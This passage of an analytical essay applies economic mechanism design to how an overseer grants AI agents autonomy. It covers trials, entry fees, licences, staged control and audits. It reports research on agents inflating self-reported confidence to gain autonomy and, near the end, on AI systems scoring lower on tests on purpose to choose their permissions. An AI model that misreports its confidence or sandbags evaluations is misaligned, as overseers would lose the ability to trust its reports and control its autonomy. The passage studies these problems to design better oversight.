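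That 0.5 is an *information rent*, the payment the overseer must make to get the developer to reveal its type. An overseer that could see the type would refuse autonomy to the unreliable agent and pay its developer nothing. With the menu, the overseer gains 0.8 from half of the agents and pays 0.5 to the developers of the other half, for an average gain of 0.15 a task, compared with 0.4 under full information. Penalty receipts would add 0.025.

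The rent falls as the cap rises:

| Largest possible penalty | Payment on the supervised track | Overseer's average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Just above 10 | 0 | 0.40 |

Without a penalty, the overseer would have to pay the developer of an unreliable agent as much as autonomy was worth to that developer, and would do no better than if it gave every agent autonomy. If the penalty is capped below 2, the overseer should drop the menu and require approval for every task.

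The overseer could also reduce the rent by granting less autonomy. If the autonomous track covered only half of the tasks, the developer of the unreliable agent would gain half as much from choosing it, and a payment of 0.25 would be enough to dissuade them. But the overseer would also lose half of its gain from reliable agents. With equal numbers of each type, it would give up 0.2 to save 0.125. If fewer than about 38% of agents were reliable, the rent would exceed the gain, and the overseer would do best to grant no autonomy.

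This dependence on the mix of agents is the menu's worst feature. Anyone can build a bad agent, and the supervised track pays people for having one. If this became widely known, the overseer could attract so many worthless agents that the share of reliable ones fell below 38%. It would need to keep them out, for example by paying only for supervised work it wanted done.

Even without such entrants, a capped menu may be worse than a trial that counts failures. Over 1,000 tasks, the menu with a cap of 5 is worth 150 to the overseer, while the 100-task trial in the previous section was worth about 350. The menu is more attractive when the job is too short for a trial, or when failures are so rare that a trial would use up most of the tasks.

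### Choosing terms before the outcome is known

An overseer that can't collect a large penalty afterwards can ask for money beforehand. The economics of this comes from work on airline ticket sales. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) studies customers who know how likely they are to want a product when they sign a contract, but learn only later whether they do. The seller screens them twice, first through their choice of contract, which reveals that likelihood, and then through their decision to use or return the product, which reveals whether they want it.

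The working paper of the same title, Courty and Li (1998), gives the example of an airline with 100 potential customers and seats that cost almost nothing to provide. Half the customers are leisure travellers, who value a trip at $600 for certain. The other half are business travellers, who are equally likely to value it at $1,000 or at nothing. If the airline waits to sell until everyone knows their plans, its best price is $600, at which it sells 75 tickets for a total of $45,000.

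Now suppose it sells tickets in advance, offering one at $600 with no refund and another at $1,000 with a full refund. A business traveller who bought the cheap ticket would pay $600 for a half chance of a trip worth $1,000, and would lose $100 on average. She therefore takes the refundable one. Leisure travellers are happy with the cheap ticket, and the airline takes $30,000 from them and $25,000 from the 25 business travellers who end up flying. (Courty and Li put the gain at a third, which would be right if half of those who actually fly were on business.)

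This works because travellers have to choose a ticket while they know only the odds that they will fly, so the two tickets are worth different amounts to business and leisure travellers. A business traveller who already knew that she would fly would buy the $600 ticket like everyone else.

In the general version with two types of traveller, each contract has an advance payment and a refund, and a traveller flies only if the trip is worth more to her than the refund. Courty and Li show that the refund for business travellers should equal the cost of the seat, so that they fly exactly when the trip is worth that cost. The airline distorts the leisure ticket to make it less tempting to business travellers. If business travellers tend to value trips more, it sets the leisure refund above the cost of a seat, and some leisure travellers give up trips that were worth taking. If business travellers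 are merely less certain how much they will value a trip, the leisure refund may be below the cost, and some leisure travellers take trips that are worth less than the seat costs. The overseer faced a similar choice when it considered cutting back one track to make it less attractive to the wrong developer.

Courty and Li also find that these distortions depend on how informative customers' early knowledge is about their eventual valuations. Uncertainty that affects everyone equally doesn't contribute to them. As long as the developer doesn't mind risk, an overseer therefore concedes rent for what the developer knows when it signs, but not for luck in the tasks that follow.

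### An entry fee for a trial

A developer submitting its agent for a trial is in the traveller's position, because it knows the agent's failure rate but not which tasks will go wrong. Suppose the overseer runs a trial of 20 tasks, with a human approving each one, and offers the developer a prize worth 100 if there are no failures. The prize might be the right to do the next 100 tasks without approval. A reliable agent has a 0.99²⁰ probability of completing the trial without a failure, so its developer expects to win about 82. An unreliable agent has a 0.9²⁰ probability, so its developer expects to win about 12.

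Only the developer of the reliable agent will pay an entry fee between 12 and 82. At a fee of 40, that developer expects a profit of 42, while the developer of the unreliable agent expects a loss of 28 and stays away. The overseer therefore learns whether the agent is reliable before it runs any tasks.

Even a reliable agent has an 18% chance of failing at least once in the trial. Since only reliable agents enter, the overseer would know that the failure was bad luck and would gain by granting autonomy anyway. But if developers expected this, the developer of an unreliable agent would also enter, paying 40 for a certain prize of 100. The trial therefore sorts developers only if the overseer will keep its word and refuse autonomy after a failure, even to an agent it believes to be reliable.

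The fee must also be non-refundable. If the developer got its 40 back after a failed trial, entering an unreliable agent would cost nothing and earn 0.12 × 60, or about 7, on average. Heumann (2020), in *Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint*, studies contracts that a buyer can cancel after learning what the product is worth, as European law allows for online purchases. In that model, the buyer can earn a rent even without private information at the start, because it keeps the good outcomes and cancels the bad ones. A cap on liability has much the same effect. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) shows that the seller in Courty and Li's problem does best with a single non-refundable price when customers who expect to value the product more are also more uncertain, in percentage terms, about its value.

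An advance fee avoids the problem of bankruptcy, because the developer pays before anything has gone wrong. But a start-up with an excellent agent may not have the money, or may not want to stake it on 20 tasks when it has an 18% chance of losing.

#### The size of the prize

The fee has to grow with the value of passing the trial. If passing earned the right to do 1,000 tasks without approval instead of 100, the developer of the unreliable agent would expect to gain 122, and a fee of 40 would no longer deter it.

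*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about medicines, where the cost of a clinical trial acts as the entry fee. In its example, a company pays $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million by running it. The trial is equally accurate in both cases, but with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the drugs approved in the billion-dollar case would be ineffective.

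Bates and colleagues then apply the argument to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that the trials cost $50 million. If a drug must succeed in two trials, a company that submits a known placebo loses money on average when approval would bring in $10 billion, but makes money on average when approval would bring in $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, a looser standard than the agency usually applies, the company would expect to make $444 million from a placebo with a $10 billion market.

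The same check applies to an agent. An unreliable agent passes the 20-task trial 12% of the time, so the prize can be at most about 8 times the fee. It passes the 100-task trial, which allows up to three failures, only 0.8% of the time, so the prize can be up to about 125 times the fee. Autonomy across a large company's systems could be worth a great deal, which is a reason to lengthen the trial as well as raise the fee.

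Bates and colleagues also prove that an overseer who doesn't know how many applicants are bad gets the best guaranteed result exactly when its terms ensure that no bad applicant can expect a profit. An entry fee can meet this condition. The capped menu fails it, because the supervised track pays the developers of unreliable agents. The guarantee covers only the overseer's result, and Bates and colleagues note that some companies with good products may stay out if they dislike risk.

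#### Trials without a fixed end

Whether a prize for a perfect record works also depends on when the trial stops. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a provider that can secretly send a customer's requests to a cheaper, worse model. This is a problem of hidden action, but the payment rule is similar. If the contract has a fixed length, the cheapest way to make the provider use the better model is to pay a large sum only if every task succeeds. If the customer instead stops at the first failure, the record always ends in a failure, so the provider is never paid and might as well use the cheap model.

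They solve this by basing pay on how much better the results so far fit the good model than the cheap one. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses the same kind of evidence for screening and adds payments in stages. The developer pays an entry fee, and the overseer rewards the developer each time the evidence for its agent reaches a new milestone.

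In the running example, the overseer can start the evidence at 1 and use Bayes' rule to multiply it by 1.1 after each clean task and by 0.1 after each failure. The chance that an unreliable agent's evidence ever reaches a level *a* is then at most 1/*a*. If the agent is unreliable, a reward of 20 at level 4 therefore costs the overseer at most 5 on average, and a reward of 50 at level 10 costs at most another 5. With an entry fee of 10, the developer of an unreliable agent can't expect a profit, no matter when the developer stops.

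A reliable agent that makes no mistakes reaches the milestones after 15 and 25 tasks. Failures delay it, but it eventually reaches both, so a patient developer expects to collect 70 in rewards for its fee of 10. If the rewards are permissions for 20 and then 50 autonomous tasks, this is a form of graded deployment in which the developer has risked its own money on the agent. The next section explains how Tian reaches stages of autonomy by a different route.

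Chugg and colleagues leave out the cost of continuing the trial after the developer has paid the entry fee. If developers had to pay for every test, one with a reliable agent might give up after an unlucky failure.

### Licences as bets

A regulator usually cares about more than one failure rate. An agent might have to be accurate, treat different groups fairly and resist misuse. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out which requirements a regulator can enforce by making providers bet on their own systems.

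The regulator in their model can test a system's outputs but can't look inside it. The regulator offers a menu of licences, each setting how much the provider may charge after each possible test result, up to a maximum *R*. The provider pays an entry fee *C*, picks a licence and then takes the test. The 20-task trial is a simple case with one licence, worth 100 after a clean record and nothing otherwise.

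What the provider knows is its *evidence distribution*, the probability of each test result for its system. Singh and colleagues ask for two things:

- *Obedience*: a provider whose system breaks the rules can't expect to earn more than *C* from any licence on the menu.
- *Feasibility*: a provider whose system follows the rules can expect to earn more than *C* from at least one licence.

If both conditions hold, and providers know whether their systems are good and care only about expected profit, every provider with a good system enters and every provider with a bad one stays out. Feasibility means only that a good provider's expected profit is above zero, so in practice a provider that barely meets the standard might not think entering is worth it.

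Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists exactly when the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. *Closed* means roughly that borderline cases count as non-compliant. *Convex* means that any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. Convexity is needed because a provider with two non-compliant systems can choose between them at random for each request, and its expected earnings from a licence are then an average of what the two systems would earn. If neither can earn more than *C*, the mixture can't either. Licences that keep out both systems therefore also keep out every mixture of them, so the menu works only if those mixtures count as non-compliant.

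A limit on a single failure rate passes this test, because if two agents each fail on at least 5% of tasks, any mixture of them does too. A checklist of several requirements can fail it. Suppose a system must be at least 90% accurate for each of two groups of users. One system is 99% accurate for the first group and 85% for the second, while another is 85% accurate for the first and 99% for the second. Each breaks the rule, but a provider that picks between them at random with equal probability is 92% accurate for both groups, which meets it.

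The mixture produces the same test results as a single well-made system that is 92% accurate for everyone. Licences that keep out both lopsided systems must also keep out the mixture, and therefore the well-made system, so the regulator can't let the well-made system in without letting at least one of the lopsided systems profit too.

Whether the mixture evades the rule depends on the rule's purpose. Singh and colleagues treat it as evasion because the provider has passed without improving either model. But users in both groups do get 92% accuracy, and a regulator that wanted only this might not object. It would still have to worry about the lopsided systems, which its licences can no longer keep out.

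Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the difficulty. The regulator can forbid all the mixtures and accept that it will turn away some good systems, or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average of the scores. An average is enforceable, but it lets a system offset poor treatment of one group with very good treatment of another, which may be what the checklist was meant to prevent.

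In one of three experiments, a regulator had banned three evidence distributions and tested a provider against each one separately. The provider mixed the three equally and got a licence. A regulator that tested against all mixtures of the three kept the provider out.

Another used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background instead of the bird. With an entry fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250, a model trained to rely less on backgrounds earned the maximum after enough test photographs, and an ordinary model never earned back its fee. The demonstration is useful, but the test was easy because the researchers defined the forbidden set as mixtures of an ordinarily trained model and random guessing. A real regulator would have to describe forbidden behaviour without having the offending model.

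The last experiment simulated a fairness rule that limited the gap between two groups to 0.6. The licences kept out providers that broke the rule, but could also discourage a provider with a gap of 0.5, because the measure used for licensing overstated the gap. Providers began to take part once their gap fell to about 0.45.

### Declaring what the agent will do

An agent's failure rate depends on its tasks, so the developer can also misreport what those tasks will be. An agent may fail on 1% of simple refunds and 12% of disputed ones. If the overseer tests it on the mix of tasks the developer reports, the developer can claim that most will be simple refunds so that the agent passes.

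deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulates a penalty for this. The developer declares a mix of tasks, and an auditor tests the agent on 400 tasks drawn from it. The agent is certified if the audit shows with high confidence that it fails on less than 5% of them. A platform then watches the tasks that actually arrive and charges the developer according to how far the declared mix was from the real one. The charge follows a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which an honest declaration has the lowest expected cost. The simulation covers 500 invented deployments, each with eight kinds of task, and sets the value of certification at 1.

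| Weight on the penalty | Truthful declarations | Chance of certifying an agent that is over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 0.2% |

The share of truthful declarations rises quickly at first, from 2.4% with no penalty to 62.2% at a weight of 2, but deVadoss proves that no finite penalty makes every developer exactly truthful. Doubling a small lie roughly doubles how much it improves the odds of certification but quadruples the extra penalty, so a small enough lie nearly always benefits the developer. The last column matters more to an overseer. At a weight of 10, about one declaration in eight is still false, but the lies are so small that they hardly ever get a bad agent certified. No real developers took part. The scheme also needs someone to see the agent's real tasks, which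 a cloud platform might be able to do but a regulator probably couldn't.

The same incentive to exaggerate arises when an agent reports its own confidence. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that a scoring rule that rewards honest confidence reports stops doing so once reporting high confidence also earns the agent autonomy. Suppose the overseer approves any task on which the agent claims a 95% chance of success, and the agent's true chance is 90%. Under the usual squared-error scoring rule, exaggerating lowers the agent's expected score by 0.05², or 0.0025, times the weight on accuracy. That weight has to be more than 400 times the value of acting autonomously to deter the exaggeration.

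A penalty of just over 10 deterred the developer of an agent with the same 90% success rate. It could be so much smaller because the developer avoided it entirely by accepting supervision. An agent under the scoring rule is penalized for failures whether or not it exaggerates, so honesty reduces its penalty only slightly. Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on language models in 540 configurations, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers each time, and found the inflated confidence they expected. The pattern also held in two other model families.

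An overseer can fine a firm but not an AI agent that reports on itself, because the agent has no money to lose. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists as an open question which contracts would lead AI agents to reveal their own capabilities.

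## A model in which screening produces staged autonomy

In most of the offers described so far, the developer chooses once, based on a fact that never changes. Tian studies a longer relationship, in which the developer's private information changes over time and the overseer sets a new limit in each period. Under the contract that is best for the overseer, a typical developer starts with little autonomy and gets more later. This happens even though nobody counts failures and the overseer learns the developer's type in the first period.

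Tian calls the informed party the AI agent. Since this party pays for its permissions, it is easier to picture the developer and its agent acting as one. Suppose an accounting platform lets developers' agents work on its customers' accounts. In each period the platform, as overseer, sets a *control level* *q*, such as how many thousand accounts an agent may handle without approval. The developer then chooses its *utilisation* *a*, a number between 0 and 1 for how heavily the agent uses that permission. The platform can recommend a level of utilisation, but may be unable to see the one the developer chooses. The developer also makes a payment *p*. The payoffs in each period are:

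- Developer: *ηq* − ½*γ*(*a* − *ā*)² − *p*
- Overseer: *βqa* − ½*q*² + *p*

The developer's type, *η*, is its private value for a unit of control. Left alone, the developer would choose the baseline utilisation *ā*, and *γ* measures how much it dislikes departing from *ā*. The overseer's gain from granting control rises with the developer's utilisation at rate *β*, but the overseer also loses ½*q*² when it grants *q* units of control.

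Developers' types in Tian's model differ in how much they value autonomy, and nothing ever fails. In the running example, both developers value autonomy equally, but their agents differ in reliability. Penalties for failures can link reliability to the value of autonomy, because they make autonomy worth more to the developer of a reliable agent than to the developer of an unreliable one. But Tian's overseer bears the same cost of control for every type, so the model leaves out the extra harm that an unreliable agent would do.

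The first type is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Each later period's type is *ρ* times the previous one plus a random shock, where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the type's *persistence*. For example, if a developer values control more because it has just signed a large client, *ρ* is the fraction of that extra value left a period later.

At date 0, the overseer commits to rules for how control, recommended utilisation and payments will depend on the developer's reports of its type throughout the relationship. The developer then decides whether to sign, knowing its first type but not the later shocks. It gets nothing if it declines, and reports its type in every period if it signs.

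### What an honest report costs the overseer

An overseer that could see the type would choose the control and utilisation that maximised the sum of the two payoffs and would set the payment to collect the whole gain. The best control level would be *γ*(*η* + *βā*)/(*γ* − *β*²), if *γ* > *β*². With *β* at 0.5, *γ* at 1 and *ā* at 0.5, this is (*η* + 0.25)/0.75, so a developer of type 0.4 would get a control level of 0.87.

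When the overseer can't see the developer's type, a developer that values control at 0.5 can claim to value it at 0.4 and pay less. Developers in Tian's model are therefore tempted to understate how much they want control, like a buyer who hides his interest in a car, whereas developers in the running example exaggerate how good their agents are.

To see what this costs the overseer, consider a single period and divide the types into 100 equal groups, at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Suppose the overseer offers one more unit of control to the group at 0.40, which values it at 0.40, so the overseer can charge 0.40 for it. A developer at 0.41 could pose as one at 0.40 and pay 0.01 less than the unit is worth to it, so the overseer has to leave the group at 0.41 another 0.01 to keep it honest. The group at 0.42 could then pose as the group at 0.41, so the overseer must leave it another 0.01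 too, and so on up the scale. Across the 60 groups above 0.40, this adds 0.60 in information rent. The extra unit's net value to the overseer is therefore 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, before counting the gain from utilisation and the cost of granting control.

This net value is called the *virtual type*. In the first period it equals *η* − (1 − *η*), where 1 − *η* is the share of developers with higher types.

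Control promised for later periods adds less rent, because the developer's first type has less effect on its later ones. A developer whose first type is 0.01 higher than another's can expect its second type to be only 0.01*ρ* higher and its third 0.01*ρ*² higher. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, call this carry-over the *impulse response* of later types to the first one, and show that it determines how much the overseer distorts later decisions. With *ρ* at 0.5, a unit of control promised for the second period adds half as much rent as one promised for the first, and a unit for the third adds a quarter as much. As in Courty and Li's model, the overseer pays no rent for the later shocks, because the developer doesn't know them when it signs.

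In period *t*, the virtual type is therefore the current type minus (1 − *η*₁)*ρ*^(*t*−1), where *η*₁ is the first type. The deduction always depends on the first type and shrinks by the factor *ρ* each period.

### The relaxed solution

The overseer can solve a simpler problem, which economists call *relaxed* because it temporarily ignores whether the developer will report honestly and follow recommendations. The overseer maximises the sum of the two payoffs, with the virtual type in place of the true one. The best control level equals the virtual type plus *β* times utilisation, and the best utilisation is *ā* + *βq*/*γ*. Together, these equations give the full-information formula for control, with the virtual type replacing the true type.

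Suppose *ρ* is 0.5 and a developer's type happens to stay at 0.4 because a shock of 0.2 offsets the decay each time.

| Period | Virtual type | Control | Shortfall from full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Control rises more than tenfold over four periods, even though the developer's value for it never changes. The gap between control and its full-information level of 0.87 halves each period.

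The low start makes lying less attractive to developers with higher types. Suppose one with a first type of 0.5 poses as this developer throughout. It gets the same control for the same payments, but expects to value each unit at 0.1 more in the first period, 0.05 more in the second, 0.025 more in the third and 0.0125 more in the fourth. If the overseer granted 0.87 in every period, lying would be worth about 0.16, ignoring discounting. With the staged path it is worth about 0.06. Withholding a unit of control wastes the same amount in any period but saves the most rent in the first, so the overseer withholds the most then.

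Tian assumes parameters that keep control above zero and utilisation below one for every type. The example doesn't meet this assumption, because developers with first types below 0.375 would get no control in the first period and some with high types would reach full utilisation. The formulas still hold for the developer whose first type is 0.4.

### Honesty, verification and obedience

The relaxed solution is useful only if the overseer can get developers to comply with it. Getting them to report their types honestly is easy. A developer that reports a lower type than its own gets less control, and the overseer can set the payments so that what the developer saves never makes up for the control it loses. This works as long as control rises with the reported type, which it does.

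At this step, Tian assumes that each report affects only the current period's terms. This is awkward because the deduction in the solution depends on *η*₁, so the first report also affects control in every later period. The conclusion still holds, because Pavan and colleagues show that when types evolve as they do in this model, it is enough for control in each period to rise with both current and past reports. A higher first report raises later control by shrinking the later deductions.

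Tian also allows for one-sided verification, under which a developer can report any type up to its true one. This doesn't change the solution, because developers are tempted to report too low, which one-sided verification doesn't prevent. It does prevent them from reporting too high, but the payments already deter that, since a developer would have to pay more for the extra control than it was worth to them. Verification does help the overseer in other settings, as the next section explains.

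Obedience is harder to secure because the overseer wants utilisation of *ā* + *βq*/*γ*, but the developer prefers *ā*. If the overseer doesn't observe utilisation, it can't just order the higher level, but it can tie payments to visible results that depend on utilisation, such as the number of accounts the agent has reconciled. For the developer to follow the recommendation, its expected payment to the overseer must fall by *βq* for each unit increase in utilisation. A developer with more control therefore needs a stronger incentive.

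Suppose the strongest incentive available is *ῑ*, perhaps because the visible results are a poor guide to utilisation. Proposition 11, Tian's main result on staged autonomy, gives the best contract in this case:

- If *βq* is at most *ῑ*, the overseer can carry out the relaxed solution unchanged.
- If *βq* is greater than *ῑ*, recommended utilisation stops at *ā* + *ῑ*/*γ*, and the overseer reduces control by *β*(*βq* − *ῑ*)/*γ*.

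In both conditions, *q* is control in the relaxed solution. The overseer reduces control in the second case because control that the developer doesn't fully use is worth less.

With *ῑ* at 0.3, the limit starts to matter once control in the relaxed solution exceeds 0.6, which happens in the third period of the example.

| Period | Incentive needed | Control | Shortfall due to information rent | Shortfall due to weak incentives |
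|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

One shortfall shrinks as the other grows. As the information rent fades, the relaxed solution grants more control, which requires a stronger incentive than the overseer has available. If the type stayed at 0.4 indefinitely, control would approach 0.80 instead of 0.87. A better way of measuring utilisation would close that gap, but waiting longer would not.

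### Persistence sets the pace

Each period's shortfall due to information rent is *ρ* times the previous one, so persistence determines how quickly the overseer extends autonomy. In the next table, the developer's type is still 0.4, but incentives are no longer limited.

| Persistence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
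| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Tian's formula covers values of *ρ* strictly between 0 and 1, but economists had solved the cases *ρ* = 0 and *ρ* = 1 decades earlier for regulated monopolies. In *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, Baron and Besanko (1984) study a regulator that commits to a pricing policy for a firm when only the firm knows its costs. They find that the policy depends on an "informativeness measure", which Pavan and colleagues describe as a two-period version of their own impulse response.

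Baron (1991), in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms*, illustrates the results with an example in which high costs are more likely than low ones. With only one period, the regulator should set the price 50% above the firm's marginal cost. The high price reduces sales, which reduces what a low-cost firm could gain by claiming high costs. If costs never change, the best long-term policy is to repeat the one-period policy every period.

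The firm's first choice reveals its costs exactly, so from the second period on the regulator could set the price equal to marginal cost, and customers would buy more. But a firm that expected this would demand a larger reward for revealing its costs in the first place. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes the regulator as committing not to use what it has learned. The bottom row of the table shows the same result for autonomy. The overseer knows from the first report that the developer's type is 0.4 and will remain so, yet it grants 0.07 in every period. A later section covers whether a real overseer would keep to such a rule.

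At the other extreme, the first type does not help predict later ones. Laffont and Tirole explain that the informed party then has no real informational advantage about later periods when it signs. All the inefficiency occurs in the first period, as in the top row of the table.

Between these extremes, the path depends on both how much the type changes and how it changes. In one of Baron's examples, the firm's cost in the second period is a random fraction of its cost in the first, and the best price is still 50% above cost. A firm whose cost starts 10% higher than another's can expect it to be 10% higher later too, so its early knowledge matters just as much, proportionally. Under Tian's rule, the shocks are added to the type, so an early advantage shrinks. Pavan and colleagues also discuss a model by Marco Battaglini with only two types, high and low, in which the distortion ends permanently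 once the customer reports a high type, even if the type later falls. An overseer in that position would lift the restriction all at once instead of in stages.

### Stages without learning from outcomes

An overseer that relies on the agent's record also starts with tight limits, but only because it is unsure about the agent. Tian's overseer has no such doubt, since the developer reports its type honestly from the start. Instead, the advantage the developer had over the overseer when it signed fades over time.

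The two explanations make opposite predictions about how an agent's persistence affects autonomy. If a developer replaced its agent with an unrelated one every month, last month's record would not be evidence about this month's agent, and an overseer that relied on records would have no reason to relax its limits. Tian's overseer, however, would stop restricting control in the second month. If the agent never changed, its record would become more informative with every task, but Tian's overseer would never extend the developer's autonomy.

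Tian's overseer also treats developers with the same current type differently. Suppose two developers have a type of 0.4 in the third period, but one began at 0.4 and the other at 0.9. With *ρ* at 0.5 and no limit on incentives, the first gets 0.67 and the second gets 0.83. An overseer that cared only about how each would use its control now would treat them alike. Tian's overseer gives the second developer more as a reward for having admitted in the first period that it valued control highly.

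Even in this model, a developer's autonomy need not rise steadily. Control rises as the deduction shrinks, but it also depends on the developer's current type, which can fall. If the developer's type dropped from 0.4 to 0.1 in the fourth period, its control would drop from 0.67 to 0.37. The most eager developer, with a first type of 1, would start with the most autonomy. It never faces a deduction for rent, because no higher type could pose as it. If it received the same shocks of 0.2, its type would fall to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475. With the incentive limit at 0.3, its control would fall every period, from 1.40 to 1.10, 0.95 and 0.88.

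### Which overseers the model fits

The overseer restricts early autonomy to keep more of the money, so the model better fits a platform that sells access than a regulator concerned with safety. An overseer that cared equally about its own money and the developer's would grant 0.87 from the start, if incentives allowed, and let the developer keep its rent. Some public regulators have a reason to limit rents. Baron's regulator counts only the benefit to consumers. Laffont and Tirole's also counts the welfare of the firm's manager, but it pays the firm out of taxes that distort the rest of the economy, so any rent has a social cost.

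A safety regulator could include the expected harm from each type of agent in its payoff. The deduction for rent would stay the same, and the solution could still work if developers of safer agents valued control more, as they might if they had to pay for failures. But if developers of more dangerous agents valued control more, the regulator might want to give less of it to developers that reported higher values. Payments could not then keep developers honest, because those that valued control most would report lower values to get more control.

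The reason for a slow start also disappears if the informed party is an AI system and the payment is a reward in training. As Bergemann and colleagues noted, such a reward need not cost any money. An overseer that can reward honesty for free saves no rent by withholding control.

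## Verifying before deployment

A safety regulator may be unable to impose large fines and may not want to wait to learn from failures. It can instead check the developer's claim about the agent's reliability before granting any autonomy.

Suppose the overseer in the running example can audit each agent by testing it on simulated tasks. The audit never fails a reliable agent and catches 80% of unreliable ones. Of 100 agents, the 50 reliable ones pass and so do 10 of the 50 unreliable ones, so a pass raises the overseer's belief that the agent is reliable from 50% to 83%. Full autonomy is then worth 0.5 per task. If the overseer wants to be 95% confident first, it needs 15 clean tasks after the audit, rather than the 31 it would need without one.

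| Policy | Overseer's average gain over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy for every agent | −100 |
| Audit, then full autonomy for every agent that passes | 300 |
| 100-task trial with human approval | 350 |
| Audit, then 100-task trial without human approval | 383 |
| Knowing every agent's type | 400 |

The audit alone does worse than the supervised trial because one in six agents that pass is unreliable, and the overseer never stops those agents. Combining the audit with an unsupervised trial works best. Agents that pass the audit start work without approval and lose their autonomy if they fail more than three times in the first 100 tasks. Without the audit, this trial would be worth only 340, because all the unreliable agents would start work without approval instead of a fifth of them.

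The overseer should therefore pay up to 33 per agent for the audit if it could otherwise run a supervised trial, and up to 300 if it couldn't run any trial. The case for an audit gets stronger as failures become rarer and more harmful. The unsupervised trial described earlier, which needs 30,000 tasks to test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, would do about 30,000 worth of damage. Simulating the same number of tasks would cost 3,000, at 0.1 per task to run and grade, and would harm nobody. But the simulation can replace the trial only if the agent fails as often in it as it would at work.

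As in a trial, the overseer also has to limit retries. If a developer can submit an unreliable agent five times, with an independent 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A pass then raises the overseer's belief that an agent is reliable to only 60%.

### Evidence that developers can withhold but not forge

An audit is informative because an unreliable agent can't easily produce a reliable agent's results, although any agent that can do a task can also fail it on purpose. Economists call such evidence one-sided. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) presents the general model, in which the claims a party can make depend on its true type. In the previous two sections, developers could claim anything and only the terms on offer kept them honest, whereas here the evidence also rules out some false claims.

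Green and Laffont ask when the *revelation principle* still holds. According to this principle, anything an overseer can achieve with some set of rules, it can also achieve with rules under which everyone does best by telling the truth. The principle can fail when evidence limits what people can claim. Suppose agents come in grades A, B and C, from most to least reliable, and a developer can exaggerate by one grade but not by two. The overseer wants to give autonomy only to A and B agents. If it accepts evidence of grade B, developers of C agents will exaggerate to get autonomy for them. If it requires evidence of grade A, developers of B agents will exaggerate to qualify, but developers of C agents can't. The overseer can therefore get the result it wants only with rules that lead developers of B agents to lie.

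The problem disappears if, whenever a C agent can pass for a B and a B can pass for an A, the C can also pass for an A. *Implementation with partial verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) suggests that this kind of condition may be too restrictive, and studies rules that don't require truthful reports. But certificates that a developer can hide but not forge do satisfy the condition. A developer with three certificates can pose as one with two or one, and a developer with two can pose as one with one.

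Asking for more proof than the job requires is a sensible response to exaggeration in general. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) studies candidates who must meet two requirements and can temporarily improve their results at a cost. Its example is European banks that reduced their liquid assets just before a quarterly report, which made one of their safety ratios look better, and replenished them afterwards. A tester that must never accept an unqualified candidate does best to set tests stricter than the real requirements and give them in a fixed order.

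Stricter tests also turn away some qualified candidates, but Qiu and Shan show that a conversation beforehand can fix this. The tester prepares two sequences of tests and asks candidates which one suits them. Every qualified candidate can pass at least one sequence. Unqualified candidates would fail both, so they gain nothing by lying. Cheap talk, which was useless to the overseer on its own, now helps choose the right test. The tester must know how hard it is to manipulate the results, because that determines how strict the tests must be.

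### Tests that decide permissions

AI companies already use test results to decide how to release their models. Bergemann and colleagues point to the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. They treat such a policy as a menu of permissions. An AI system's test score determines which permissions it gets, so it can select among them by scoring lower on purpose, but it can't score above its abilities. Whether the menu works depends on whether more capable systems have the same goals as the overseer.

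The model can be pictured as a spending limit. Suppose an AI system buys computing time for the overseer. The right amount to spend, in thousands of dollars, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the system knows it. The overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and the amount spent. The system prefers to spend *b* more than the right amount, where *b* is its *bias*. Its capability *c* is the largest purchase it can make. The overseer sees neither *b* nor *c* directly, but it knows how bias varies with capability and can set a different spending limit for each test score.

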